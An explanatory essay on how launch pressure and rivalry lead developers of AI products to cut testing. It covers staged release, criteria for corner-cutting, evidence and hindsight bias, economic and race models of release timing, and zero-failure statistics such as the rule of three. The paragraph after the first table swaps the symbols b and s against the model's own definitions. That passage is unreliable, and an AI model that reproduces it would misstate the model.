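# Corner-cutting under launch pressure: what rushed narrow AI systems show about testing, and what carries over to general-purpose models

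## What launch pressure and corner-cutting are

Corner-cutting means skipping, shrinking or overriding a check to save time. Launch pressure is anything that makes delay harmful to a product's developer. It can come from a rival with a similar product, investors, an executive's deadline, a regulator's timetable or a public emergency. Accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) often discuss the two together, because companies have put driverless cars, medical devices, hiring software and chatbots in front of the public while under pressure to move quickly.

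The usual explanation for corner-cutting is competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that companies often race to offer the first product rather than the safest, and that a developer who follows rigorous safety procedures will be slower and may lose out to one who does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, warns that a company which delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Both are claims about incentives. Nobody can tell whether the incentive changed how a particular company handled a particular test without first knowing what the test was for and who had the power to waive it.

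### Testing, and who decides to launch

A narrow AI system does one defined job, such as driving in a mapped part of a city or reading one type of scan. A general-purpose model can take on many tasks, including ones that its developer never listed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes a model, which is the trained core, from a system, which adds an interface, filters, web access and whatever else turns that core into a product. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system. Many safeguards, the technical or human measures that limit harm when something fails, belong to the system, such as a content filter or a driver ready to brake in a self-driving test car. A company can therefore make a launch more dangerous by weakening or removing these safeguards, even if it doesn't change the model.

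Testing normally starts offline, on stored data. For example, a company might run a program that looks for bleeding in head scans on several thousand old scans whose diagnoses doctors have already settled, and count the misses. This retrospective test is quick and cheap, but the company learns little from it about how the program will handle the blurred images, unusual patients and hurried staff of a working hospital. Trials in controlled settings, such as a simulator, a closed track or one ward under a research protocol, come closer to validation, which means evidence that the system does its intended job in the conditions where people will use it. Prospective tests, on new cases as they arise, come closer still. Developers of general-purpose models rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and on red-teaming, in which people or programs look for weaknesses by acting as attackers.

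Developers then introduce the system to live use in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a typical order for systems that learn by trial and error: held-out scenarios, simulator stress tests, replay on a digital copy of the real installation, "shadow mode", a limited "canary" release, and full deployment only once the developer has tested the monitoring and the means of rolling back. In shadow mode, the new system logs what it would have done while the old one stays in control. In a canary release, it handles a small share of real cases. Engineers take these steps because offline results do not fully predict live behaviour. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on how software teams organise their work, cites an interview study in which practitioners said they release in stages because they cannot tell how a model will behave in live use until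 it is there.

A staged release opens a system to users in steps, each conditional on the results of the last, and the conditions matter more than the steps. In the scheme that *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes, a serious violation of the agreed limits in the offline check stops a candidate system before it receives live traffic. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that the organisation set stopping criteria before a limited rollout. A team that sets them after seeing the results, with a launch date a week away, can usually find a reason to carry on. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, write that staging gives little protection if moving ahead is the default and halting requires proof of failure. They compare this with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle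 *Challenger* in 1986, when engineers who urged caution had to show that the launch was unsafe.

Some faults get through any test. The harm expected from them after launch is called residual harm, and developers find out about it through monitoring, which is often missing. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a critique of how developers evaluate their own systems, only 9% of the AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

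Who decides to launch depends on the field. A medical device normally needs a regulator's permission, and so does a driverless taxi in some places. In most other cases the developer's own executives decide, often using test results from their own staff. *The Watchtower Imperative* treats this as a structural fault, because the people who scope the tests work for an organisation that gains from launching. For general-purpose models, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 that tie release to test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises these frameworks. Meta's framework, for instance, forbids releasing a model in its "high" risk class, and Nvidia's requires an independent committee to approve a model with the top risk score. The frameworks are mostly voluntary, although the European Union, South Korea and California have begun to add legal duties.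 A company can also rewrite its own framework, which makes it harder to say what it was obliged to do.

### When a fast launch is a cut corner

A developer has cut a corner when four conditions hold together.

1. The developer owed the check under a standard known at the time. The standard may be a law, a regulator's guidance, settled practice in the industry or the company's own written test plan.
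2. The developer skipped the check, shrank it or overrode its result.
3. The reason was time.
4. The developer could have known the risk of going without the check.

Competitive corner-cutting adds a fifth condition: the time pressure came from fear that a rival would release first.

The company with the head-scan program meets all five conditions. Its test plan calls for a prospective test at three hospitals over six months. In the second month, a competitor announces a launch date, and the chief executive cuts the test to one hospital and eight weeks despite a written warning from the head of testing. The conditions hold even if the program turns out to work perfectly, because corner-cutting depends on what the company did before launch.

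Now suppose the same company, facing the same competitor, hires more staff, brings in six more hospitals and collects the planned number of cases in ten weeks. It launches quickly because of a rival, but it has skipped none of the required testing, provided the plan called for a number of cases and not for six months of follow-up on each patient.

Small changes to the story produce cases that look like corner-cutting but aren't. If an analyst loads the wrong file and two hundred difficult scans drop out of the test, that is an honest mistake. If hospitals later buy a new kind of scanner that nobody had reason to expect, and its images confuse the program, the company didn't know about the problem. If the company finishes its test, launches, and then hides reports of missed bleeds, it has concealed a fault after the fact. That may be worse than cutting a corner, but it isn't evidence about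 how the company tested the program. And if, in an epidemic, the company and the regulator publicly agree to release the program after the offline test alone, tell hospitals what testing is missing, and keep a radiologist on every case, they have openly justified an early release, and patients may well benefit from it.

The last of these depends on who may relax a standard. If a company could do so just by changing its mind, it could never break its own rules. A sensible rule is to count a waiver as open if someone writes down the reasons before the launch and either the body that set the standard agrees to the waiver or the people who will bear the risk know about it. An executive who privately crosses out a line of the test plan has overridden the standard.

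Error and corner-cutting also differ in the person's state of mind. *Understanding factors that influence unintentional insider threat*, a study of how staff cause security lapses without meaning to, found experienced people skipping steps they did not think important. It classes this as "routine violation", meaning a habitual departure from procedure. Participants rated their time pressure at only 2.8 on a five-point scale, and mentioned convenience and efficiency as well as time. So we can't conclude from a skipped step alone that a deadline caused it. Research on building sites points to a link between time pressure and broken safety rules, but *Structural model of factors contributing to the motivational problem of taking shortcuts*, a Saudi study, calls the subject "much-disputed".

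The definition is hard to apply in a young industry with no settled standard. Barkett and colleagues observe that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline. By that baseline, if every company tests too little, none of them is cutting corners. A company can instead be judged against what it had planned, what its own staff warned about, and what neighbouring fields already required. The definition will still miss some cases in the newest fields, where there is the least written material to judge a company against.

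The other is drift. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the *Challenger* launch, coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for how a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers had recorded erosion in the shuttle's O-ring seals for years, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues contrast this with the "amoral calculator", the manager who weighs the cost of a violation against the gain and goes ahead. Corner-cutting as defined above does not require such a calculation. The developer only needs to have been able to know the risk, so drift counts wherever the older standard is on record and schedule pressure weakened it. It does not count where staff followed every procedure but the procedures were poor. Barkett and colleagues think such cases are a large part of the danger in AI,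 and if they are right, launch pressure can do harm without anyone cutting a corner.

The condition about knowable risk has a close relative in the law of negligence. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. Take a test that would delay a launch by eight weeks at a cost of $2 million, and suppose the fault it might catch would do $50 million of damage. The test is worth running if the chance that it prevents that damage is above 4%. A rival about to launch raises B, because each week of delay now costs more sales, and leaves P and L where they were. The comparison with negligence only goes so far. A negligence suit needs an injured plaintiff, while a corner can be cut and hurt nobody. A check can also be owed and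 still fail Hand's test, in which case the developer's remedy is to argue for changing the standard.

### Where the pressure comes from

Competitive timing pressure comes from the fear that a rival will release first. It is only one kind of launch pressure, though writers on AI tend to call any kind of haste a race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, mentions two sources of haste together. When a competitor announces a breakthrough, other companies feel pressure to respond with releases of their own. Public companies must also show investors progress every quarter, which leaves little room for safety work that takes months. Only the first of these is competitive timing pressure. An investor may want revenue this year from a company with no competitor, a founder may have promised a date on stage, or a permit may be about to lapse. In an epidemic, the pressure comes from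 people who need the product.

Some of the standard examples of harm from competition involve cost-cutting as well as, or instead of, launch pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues give three from outside AI. Ford designed and built the Pinto on a 25-month plan while imported cars were taking a growing share of American sales, and delivered it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing was hurrying to compete with Airbus, and two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. In Bhopal, gas leaked in 1984 from the pesticide plant of a Union Carbide subsidiary, where the company had neglected maintenance and training to cut costs as profits fell. Bhopal may show how competition leads companies to cut spending, but it involved no launch or deadline, so it isn't evidence about launch pressure. The Boeing case was also partly about money. According to Barkett and colleagues, modifying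 the old 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it spared airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots.

The source of the pressure matters because the remedies differ. If it comes from rivals, a rule that binds them all or an agreement among them removes the reason to hurry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the concern in OpenAI's Charter about advanced AI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and proposes that laboratories coordinate on safety research. Such an agreement would do little if the pressure came from a chief executive's promise to the board to launch by December. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for taking rivals seriously, since players who fell behind in its laboratory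 game chose the unsafe option more often.

The sources of pressure are often hard to separate in practice. Investors press harder when a competitor is gaining, and a manager who wants a project finished may invoke a competitor to win the argument. It helps to know what reasons people inside the company gave at the time and whether the company cut testing when a competitor acted. Barkett and colleagues suggest a similar check on timing for AI laboratories' safety policies. They expect revisions to follow new safety information if a company is learning, but competitive events if its standards are eroding.

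### Grades of evidence

Evidence that pressure weakened a test comes in six grades, from the strongest down.

1. Official findings. A crash investigator, a regulator, a court or a legislative committee with power to demand records states what happened. A congressional investigation of the 737 MAX, for example, found that managers at the US aviation regulator had overruled their own engineers.
2. Internal documents. Emails, test plans and meeting notes from before the launch show what people knew and what reasons they gave. The usual weakness is selection, since whoever releases the documents also chooses them.
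3. Named testimony. A present or former employee speaks under their own name and can be challenged on it, as William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, did in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2024.
4. Anonymous testimony. A journalist vouches for the source, and readers cannot weigh the source's motives or vantage point.
5. Allegations in lawsuits. A complaint sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove. Most civil cases settle before trial, so many allegations never meet a test.
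6. Inference from a bad outcome. The product failed, therefore somebody must have rushed it.

A document attached to a complaint still counts as a document, and a verdict counts as a finding. The order is a rule of thumb, because three anonymous engineers who agree on dates and details may be stronger evidence than one named executive with a grievance.

Each grade applies to a single claim, not to a whole case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is about far larger disasters, but its point that "evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway" also holds for a delayed product. An official report may establish that a company switched off a safeguard, while the only evidence of why is an unnamed source in a newspaper. The evidence is usually weakest on motive, and two of the five conditions are about motive, namely that the reason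 was time pressure and that a rival caused it. Even named testimony can be consistent with opposing explanations. Barkett and colleagues concede that the departures of safety researchers from AI laboratories fit both eroding standards and organisations adapting under difficult conditions.

### Why a bad outcome proves little

People who know how events turned out judge the earlier decisions more harshly. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, distinguishes two forms. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was before. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, however likely that result was.

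Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how hindsight affects judgments about whether someone should have taken a precaution, which is the question that matters for launches. They played 76 Stanford students a recorded hearing about a drawbridge. Hiring a winter operator would cost the city $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so the precaution made sense if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10%. One group of 25 had to decide in advance, and 6 of them (24%) would have hired the operator. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, with instructions to judge by what the city knew at the time, and 29 of them (57%) held the city responsible. About half of the trial group also heard a judge's warning about hindsight, but it made no significant difference. Of those who heard it, 56% found against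 the city, compared with 58% of those who didn't. The participants were students deciding alone, and the trial version left out the usual instruction on burden of proof, which may have enlarged the gap.

Outcome bias shows up in larger samples. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a set of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a classic experiment about a surgeon's decision to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the operation carried an 8% risk of death in the first version and only 2% in the second.

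Outcomes are still useful evidence. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that bad decisions do tend to produce worse results than good ones, and that an outcome is informative to the extent that it was more likely under one account of the facts than under the other. Suppose 100 companies launch a product, 20 of them after cutting a corner, and that cutting a corner doubles the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 10%. The 20 will have two accidents on average, and the other 80 will have four. News of an accident should therefore raise the probability that the company cut a corner from 20% to 33%. That increase is a reason to examine the company's records, but it isn't enough to conclude that the company cut a corner.

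The same figures can mislead in a second way. Four of the six accidents happened to companies that had cut no corners, so someone who read only accident reports might conclude that careful launches are the dangerous ones. Surfing Complexity's *The perils of outcome-based analysis* (2024) makes the same point with road deaths. In the United States, 32% of them involve drunk drivers and the other 68% involve sober ones. Those percentages alone make driving sober look about twice as deadly as driving drunk, because they leave out how many sober drivers arrive safely.

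That information is mostly missing for AI launches too. Investigators, reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers look for skipped checks after something has gone wrong. A company that cut its testing in half and had no serious problems afterward leaves little trace. So does one that held a product back, though a few such decisions become known, as with the recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. A collection of failures can show that launch pressure sometimes weakens testing, and by what steps, but not at what rate. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them so fully, and they acknowledge that the cases establish how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure".

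## Why a rival makes an earlier launch pay

Documented cases rarely show how strong the incentive to cut testing was. Software engineers and economists have instead worked out when a developer who counted only costs would stop testing, and how a competitor would change that timing.

### When to stop testing

Each week of testing costs money, and it usually turns up fewer new faults than the week before. The faults it misses come to light after release, when they cost more to fix. Engineers call the choice of a stopping date the software release problem. Ito, Dohi and colleagues, in *The Software Release Games Revised*, credit the first treatment to Okumoto and Goel (1980), who added up three costs:

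C(t) = c₁t + c₂N(t) + c₃[N(T) − N(t)].

Here t is the time spent testing, N(t) is the number of faults the developer expects to have found by then, and T is the end of the product's working life. A unit of testing time costs c₁. Fixing a fault costs c₂ before release and a larger amount, c₃, afterwards. The total cost is lowest when the rate at which testing finds new faults has fallen to c₁/(c₃ − c₂). Suppose a month of testing costs $20,000 and a fault costs $2,000 more to fix after release than before. The developer should then stop testing once it turns up fewer than ten new faults a month.

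So even a developer with no competitor should release a product that still has some faults. Later researchers changed the assumptions about how faults appear and which costs matter, but according to Ito and colleagues, most still considered only a single developer.

### A simple model with a rival in it

The model below keeps the same trade-off and adds a rival. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

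A firm has a product that would do an expected harm of H if it launched today. Testing for t months reduces this to a residual harm of H·exp(−bt), where b measures how fast testing removes danger. Every month of delay costs the firm k. Through lawsuits, recalls and lost customers the firm bears a share s of whatever harm remains, and other people bear the rest. The firm therefore chooses t to minimise

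kt + sH·exp(−bt).

It should keep testing until another month would cost as much as it saves, which happens when k = bsH·exp(−bt). Solving for t gives

t* = (1/b)·ln(bsH/k),

as long as bsH is greater than k. If it isn't, the firm does best to launch without testing at all. Putting t* back into the formula for residual harm gives k/(bs).

Suppose b = 0.5, H = 400 and s = 0.5, with money in millions of dollars. With no rival, delay costs 10 a month, so the firm tests for 4.6 months and leaves a harm of 40. If a competitor announces a similar product, each month of delay costs 40 in lost sales, so the firm tests for 1.8 months and leaves a harm of 160.

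| Situation | k | s | b | Months of testing | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 40 |
| Rival | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 160 |
| Rival, and the firm bears all the harm | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 80 |
| Rival, and testing works twice as fast | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 80 |

Residual harm depends on the cost of delay (k), the share of harm the firm bears (b) and the speed of testing (s). In the last row, the firm spends less time testing than in the second row but leaves half as much harm, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But to cancel a fourfold rise in k, b × s would have to rise fourfold. Making the firm pay for all the harm would only double b, so testing would also have to become twice as fast.

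The residual harm at launch, k/(bs), does not depend on the initial danger H. A firm whose product starts out twice as dangerous tests for 1.4 months longer and launches with the same residual harm.

Much of what the firm loses by delaying is not a loss to society, because the rival makes the sales instead. Suppose this is true of the whole increase in k, so that delay still costs society only 10 a month when there is a rival. Counting all the harm, the total cost is then 86 for the launch without a rival, 178 for the rushed launch, and 80 for a launch at the best possible date, after six months of testing. In this example, the firm's disregard for half the harm matters little until a rival appears.

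Launching at 1.8 months counts as cutting a corner only if the firm's test plan or another standard called for more testing, but the harm is the same either way.

### What the simple model leaves out

The firm in the model knows how dangerous its product is and how quickly testing will improve it, but in practice firms often test to find these things out. In the model, the cost of delay grows at a constant rate, although a rival's launch may take many customers at once. The model also leaves out the benefit to users of getting the product sooner, and testing ends at launch. Software companies keep finding faults after launch through customers' error reports, which August and Niculescu (2013) include in their analysis of release dates, and can fix them with a patch.

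Most of the cost of a patch is in writing it, so a vendor with many customers has a reason to release a buggier product early and fix it later. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a competitor to their model and found that the firm with the more valuable product always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm spends more on patches, and customers may be better off as a result. In the 2006 version of the paper, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. That conclusion fits office software better than cars or medical devices, because a patch can't help someone the fault has already injured.

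There is also evidence that bearing a larger share of the harm does not always lead a company to test longer. A company that hosts software on its own servers bears more of the harm from defects than one that sells copies for customers to run, so under the simple model it should test longer. *Patching the Cloud* finds instead that the hosting company does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them. Hosting changes other things besides who bears the harm, and those changes can outweigh the effect of the larger share.

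### When both developers choose

The simple model represents the rival only as a larger k, although a real rival is making the same calculation about the first firm. The earliest formal version that Ito and colleagues discuss is a "software release game" from 1995, in which two developers pick release dates for similar products. A product's chance of selling rises at first, as its faults disappear, and later declines. If the rival releases first, the slower developer can sell only if the rival's product has failed in the market. The solution has been troublesome. Ito and colleagues replaced the original one, and *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games* (Saito and Dohi, 2020) returned to the problem twenty years later.

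*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives a clearer account of launch dates. In its model, two firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can launch in the first period, or spend that period on beta testing and then decide whether to launch. If a firm launches an unsafe product, it causes harm, and the firm pays its liability and withdraws the product. A firm that launches a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market.

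Some invented numbers show how this works. Each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, and one period of testing always reveals the problem. A safe product earns 1 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs the firm 10. A firm with a head start keeps 70% of the market. If both firms launch at once, they split the market and each pays half the usual liability. These are one firm's expected profits over the two periods:

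| | Rival tests first | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 0.495 | 0.333 |
| Firm launches at once | 0.557 | 0.445 |

Launching immediately earns a firm more whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore launch untested and earn 0.445 each, though each would earn 0.495 if both tested. Each product also has a 10% chance of being unsafe at launch, even though a perfect test was available. If the head start were worth nothing, so that a late entrant still got half the market, both firms would do better to test.

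Choi and colleagues also find cases in which competition makes firms too slow. If two products are built similarly and in-house tests are poor, a rival's launch is the best available test, and each firm may prefer to let the other go first. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the outcome in their model shifts from rushed launches to too few early launches, and then to none, with or without competition. In some conditions a firm rushes only because it expects the other to, so both may rush or both may wait.

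### Races for a single prize

Other models concern a race to build very powerful AI, where coming first matters far more than it does for most products. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, each with a fixed level of capability. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Teams also differ in "enmity", which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival's success at all, to 1, where it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

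When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that gives up a little safety slightly improves its chance of winning but makes its own victory more dangerous. That danger matters to its decision only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Each team therefore has less reason to preserve safety as the number of teams grows. They settle on a safety level of μ/(en), where e is enmity and μ is the top of the capability range, or on full safety if μ/(en) is at least 1.

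The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team can use it to judge when cutting safety will help it win. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind gives up enough safety to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues note some exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than safety. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that situation, and they seldom win against many rivals. When enmity is low and capability counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capability than to know only their own.

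Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask which habits would spread through a population of developers that imitate whoever earns more. Developers race in pairs over many rounds. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe ones move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A third type starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last move. (People played a version of this game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.)

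When the race is short and the prize is large, the result depends on the risk of a setback and the speed gained by ignoring safety. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, developers as a group do better by being safe once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. The 3 comes from how developers divide the prize. An unsafe developer wins all of it against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5. That is three times the total for a safe developer, who wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one.

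Between 33% and 78%, the developers all end up worse off, and regulation helps. Above 78%, they choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that a safety rule would reduce welfare, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Even when they extend the model to include shared setbacks, the damage falls only on the developers. Their finding is therefore not an argument against protecting bystanders, who bear much of the harm when a car or a diagnostic program fails.

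*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for haste that the models so far combine. One is the contest for the prize, which works like a high k. The other is the harm that a laboratory's speed imposes on others, which works like a low s. In Gan's example, three laboratories go through the period in which AI takes over AI research. They finish in 18 months if they race, and would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for about 65% of the risk that racing adds compared with the common rule. If racing carries a 25% chance, the contest accounts for 44% of the added risk.

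Those percentages are less solid than they look, because Gan assumed how fast the laboratories race and then set the strength of the contest to produce that speed. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other forces could not explain. The more useful finding here is that when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals only partly match the slowdown, and the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds them all. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed.

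A robotaxi company that launches second can still find passengers, and a faulty hiring program does not put its competitors out of business. Models with a single prize therefore probably overstate the incentive to rush narrow products.

### When pressure spoils the estimate of danger

A firm that tests too little may also misjudge how much danger remains. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model tests for abilities such as deception or helping someone build a weapon. They rank the tests by the severity of the danger each can detect. They estimate a system's danger by the most severe ability that any test has found, so any error from missing tests makes the estimate too low.

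Suppose danger runs from 0 to 10, and the developer wants to know when a system passes 5. If the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, the chance of never noticing is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If the developer stops paying for new tests and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to exp(−0.5 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%.

Bova and colleagues then simulate a developer that spends heavily on new tests at first and cuts back quickly as market pressure grows. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for some time. Eventually the systems outgrow them, and a large error appears just past the threshold the developer was watching for. A good record up to that point could lead people to think they understand the danger. Bova and colleagues assume the cut in spending, based on earlier race models and tentative signs from the industry, so the simulation shows what such a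 cut would do and is not evidence that companies make one.

The same mistake leads to more harm than expected in the simple launch model. If the firm with no rival believes that H is 200 when it is 400, it stops testing after 3.2 months. It expects the remaining harm to be 40, but the actual figure is 80.

### When caution is the better strategy

Competition need not work against safety. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Reputation can too. Customers who leave a company after an accident make it bear more of the harm, and customers who wait for a reliable product make delay less costly. Suppose that, in the simple model, such customers raise s from 0.5 to 0.8 and a rival pushes k up to 16 instead of 40. The firm then tests for 4.6 months and leaves a harm of 40, the same as with no rival.

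How far real customers behave like this depends on the market. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that demand for safety and security may be higher or lower depending on how AI companies make money. Customers also have to find out which developers were careless. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer loses all its customers if its neglect of safety becomes known. But if the chance of exposure is only 10%, the threat reduces the developer's expected revenue by only 10%.

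Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that competition affects how long software vendors take to fix known security flaws. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* describes two reasons for vendors to hurry. Users compare vendors that share a flaw and penalise the slow ones, and one vendor's patch can reveal the flaw in everyone else's product. But patch dates are public, while customers can seldom tell how long a company tested a product before launch, so competition could speed up repairs and still shorten testing.

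Liability works even when customers never hear of the problem, as long as the victims can sue. Choi and colleagues calculate that, in the one-firm version of their model, the firm's incentives match society's when its liability equals D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of profit. If an accident would do $300 million of damage and consumers gain $2 for every $1 the firm earns, the right liability is $100 million. This is less than the full damage because the firm doesn't receive the full benefit either. With two firms, correct liability isn't enough, because each still wants to launch before the other.

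Firms may also hold back out of self-interest if a disaster would ruin all of them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, racing at full speed is no longer in either firm's interest, and they can hold each other to a slower pace. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. For an ordinary product, the closest parallel is an accident that turns customers or regulators against the whole industry.

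Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can keep new capabilities secret for a time, because a firm that speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can use what they know only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can speed up when a rival does. Companies that release one version after another are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but only if each can see what the others are doing before they launch.

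## What a shortened test can miss

In the simple launch model, every month of testing removes the same fraction of the remaining danger. That is fairly accurate for common faults, which turn up early in any reasonable test. But a product can pass hundreds of trials without showing a rare fault, so a short test and a long one can both end with no failures recorded.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n test cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean cases can ask how large p could be before that result became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of p that solves

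(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which matters when n is small.

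The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% after 10,000 clean trials and 0.75% after 400. At a million uses a day, those bounds correspond to 300 and 7,500 failures a day. If the true rate is one failure in 1,000 uses, a test of 400 trials has a 67% chance of showing no failures, while a test of 10,000 is almost certain to show at least one.

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds in later decisions out of caution may leave people worse off. A hospital might reject a new program that had no failures in 400 trials because its upper bound of 0.75% is higher than the current program's 0.5% failure rate, even though the new program could easily be better.

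*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 20 of the 400 trials involved children, the bound for children is about 14%.

Small tests are still useful for catching frequent faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes engineers who screened customer-service programs with batches of 100 simulated conversations, each batch taking under ten minutes. The screen caught failed calls to other software and a faulty server configuration. But even a batch of 100 with no failures can't rule out a failure rate of up to 3%. The engineers also used stand-ins for any tool that changes records, so the screen could not reveal problems with the real tools' delays or side effects.

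### How far a driverless car would have to drive

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. The distance is about 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

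That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. By the same statistics, a single death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to measure a car's failure rate and to show that the car outperforms human drivers. The times are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
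|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

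Robotaxi companies now run far larger fleets, which reduces the years but not the miles, and they cover many of those miles after launch.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same, independent chance of a death. It also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same during the test, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes in an exchange quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Finally, it treats the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, although that rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Relaxing these assumptions generally makes the task harder.

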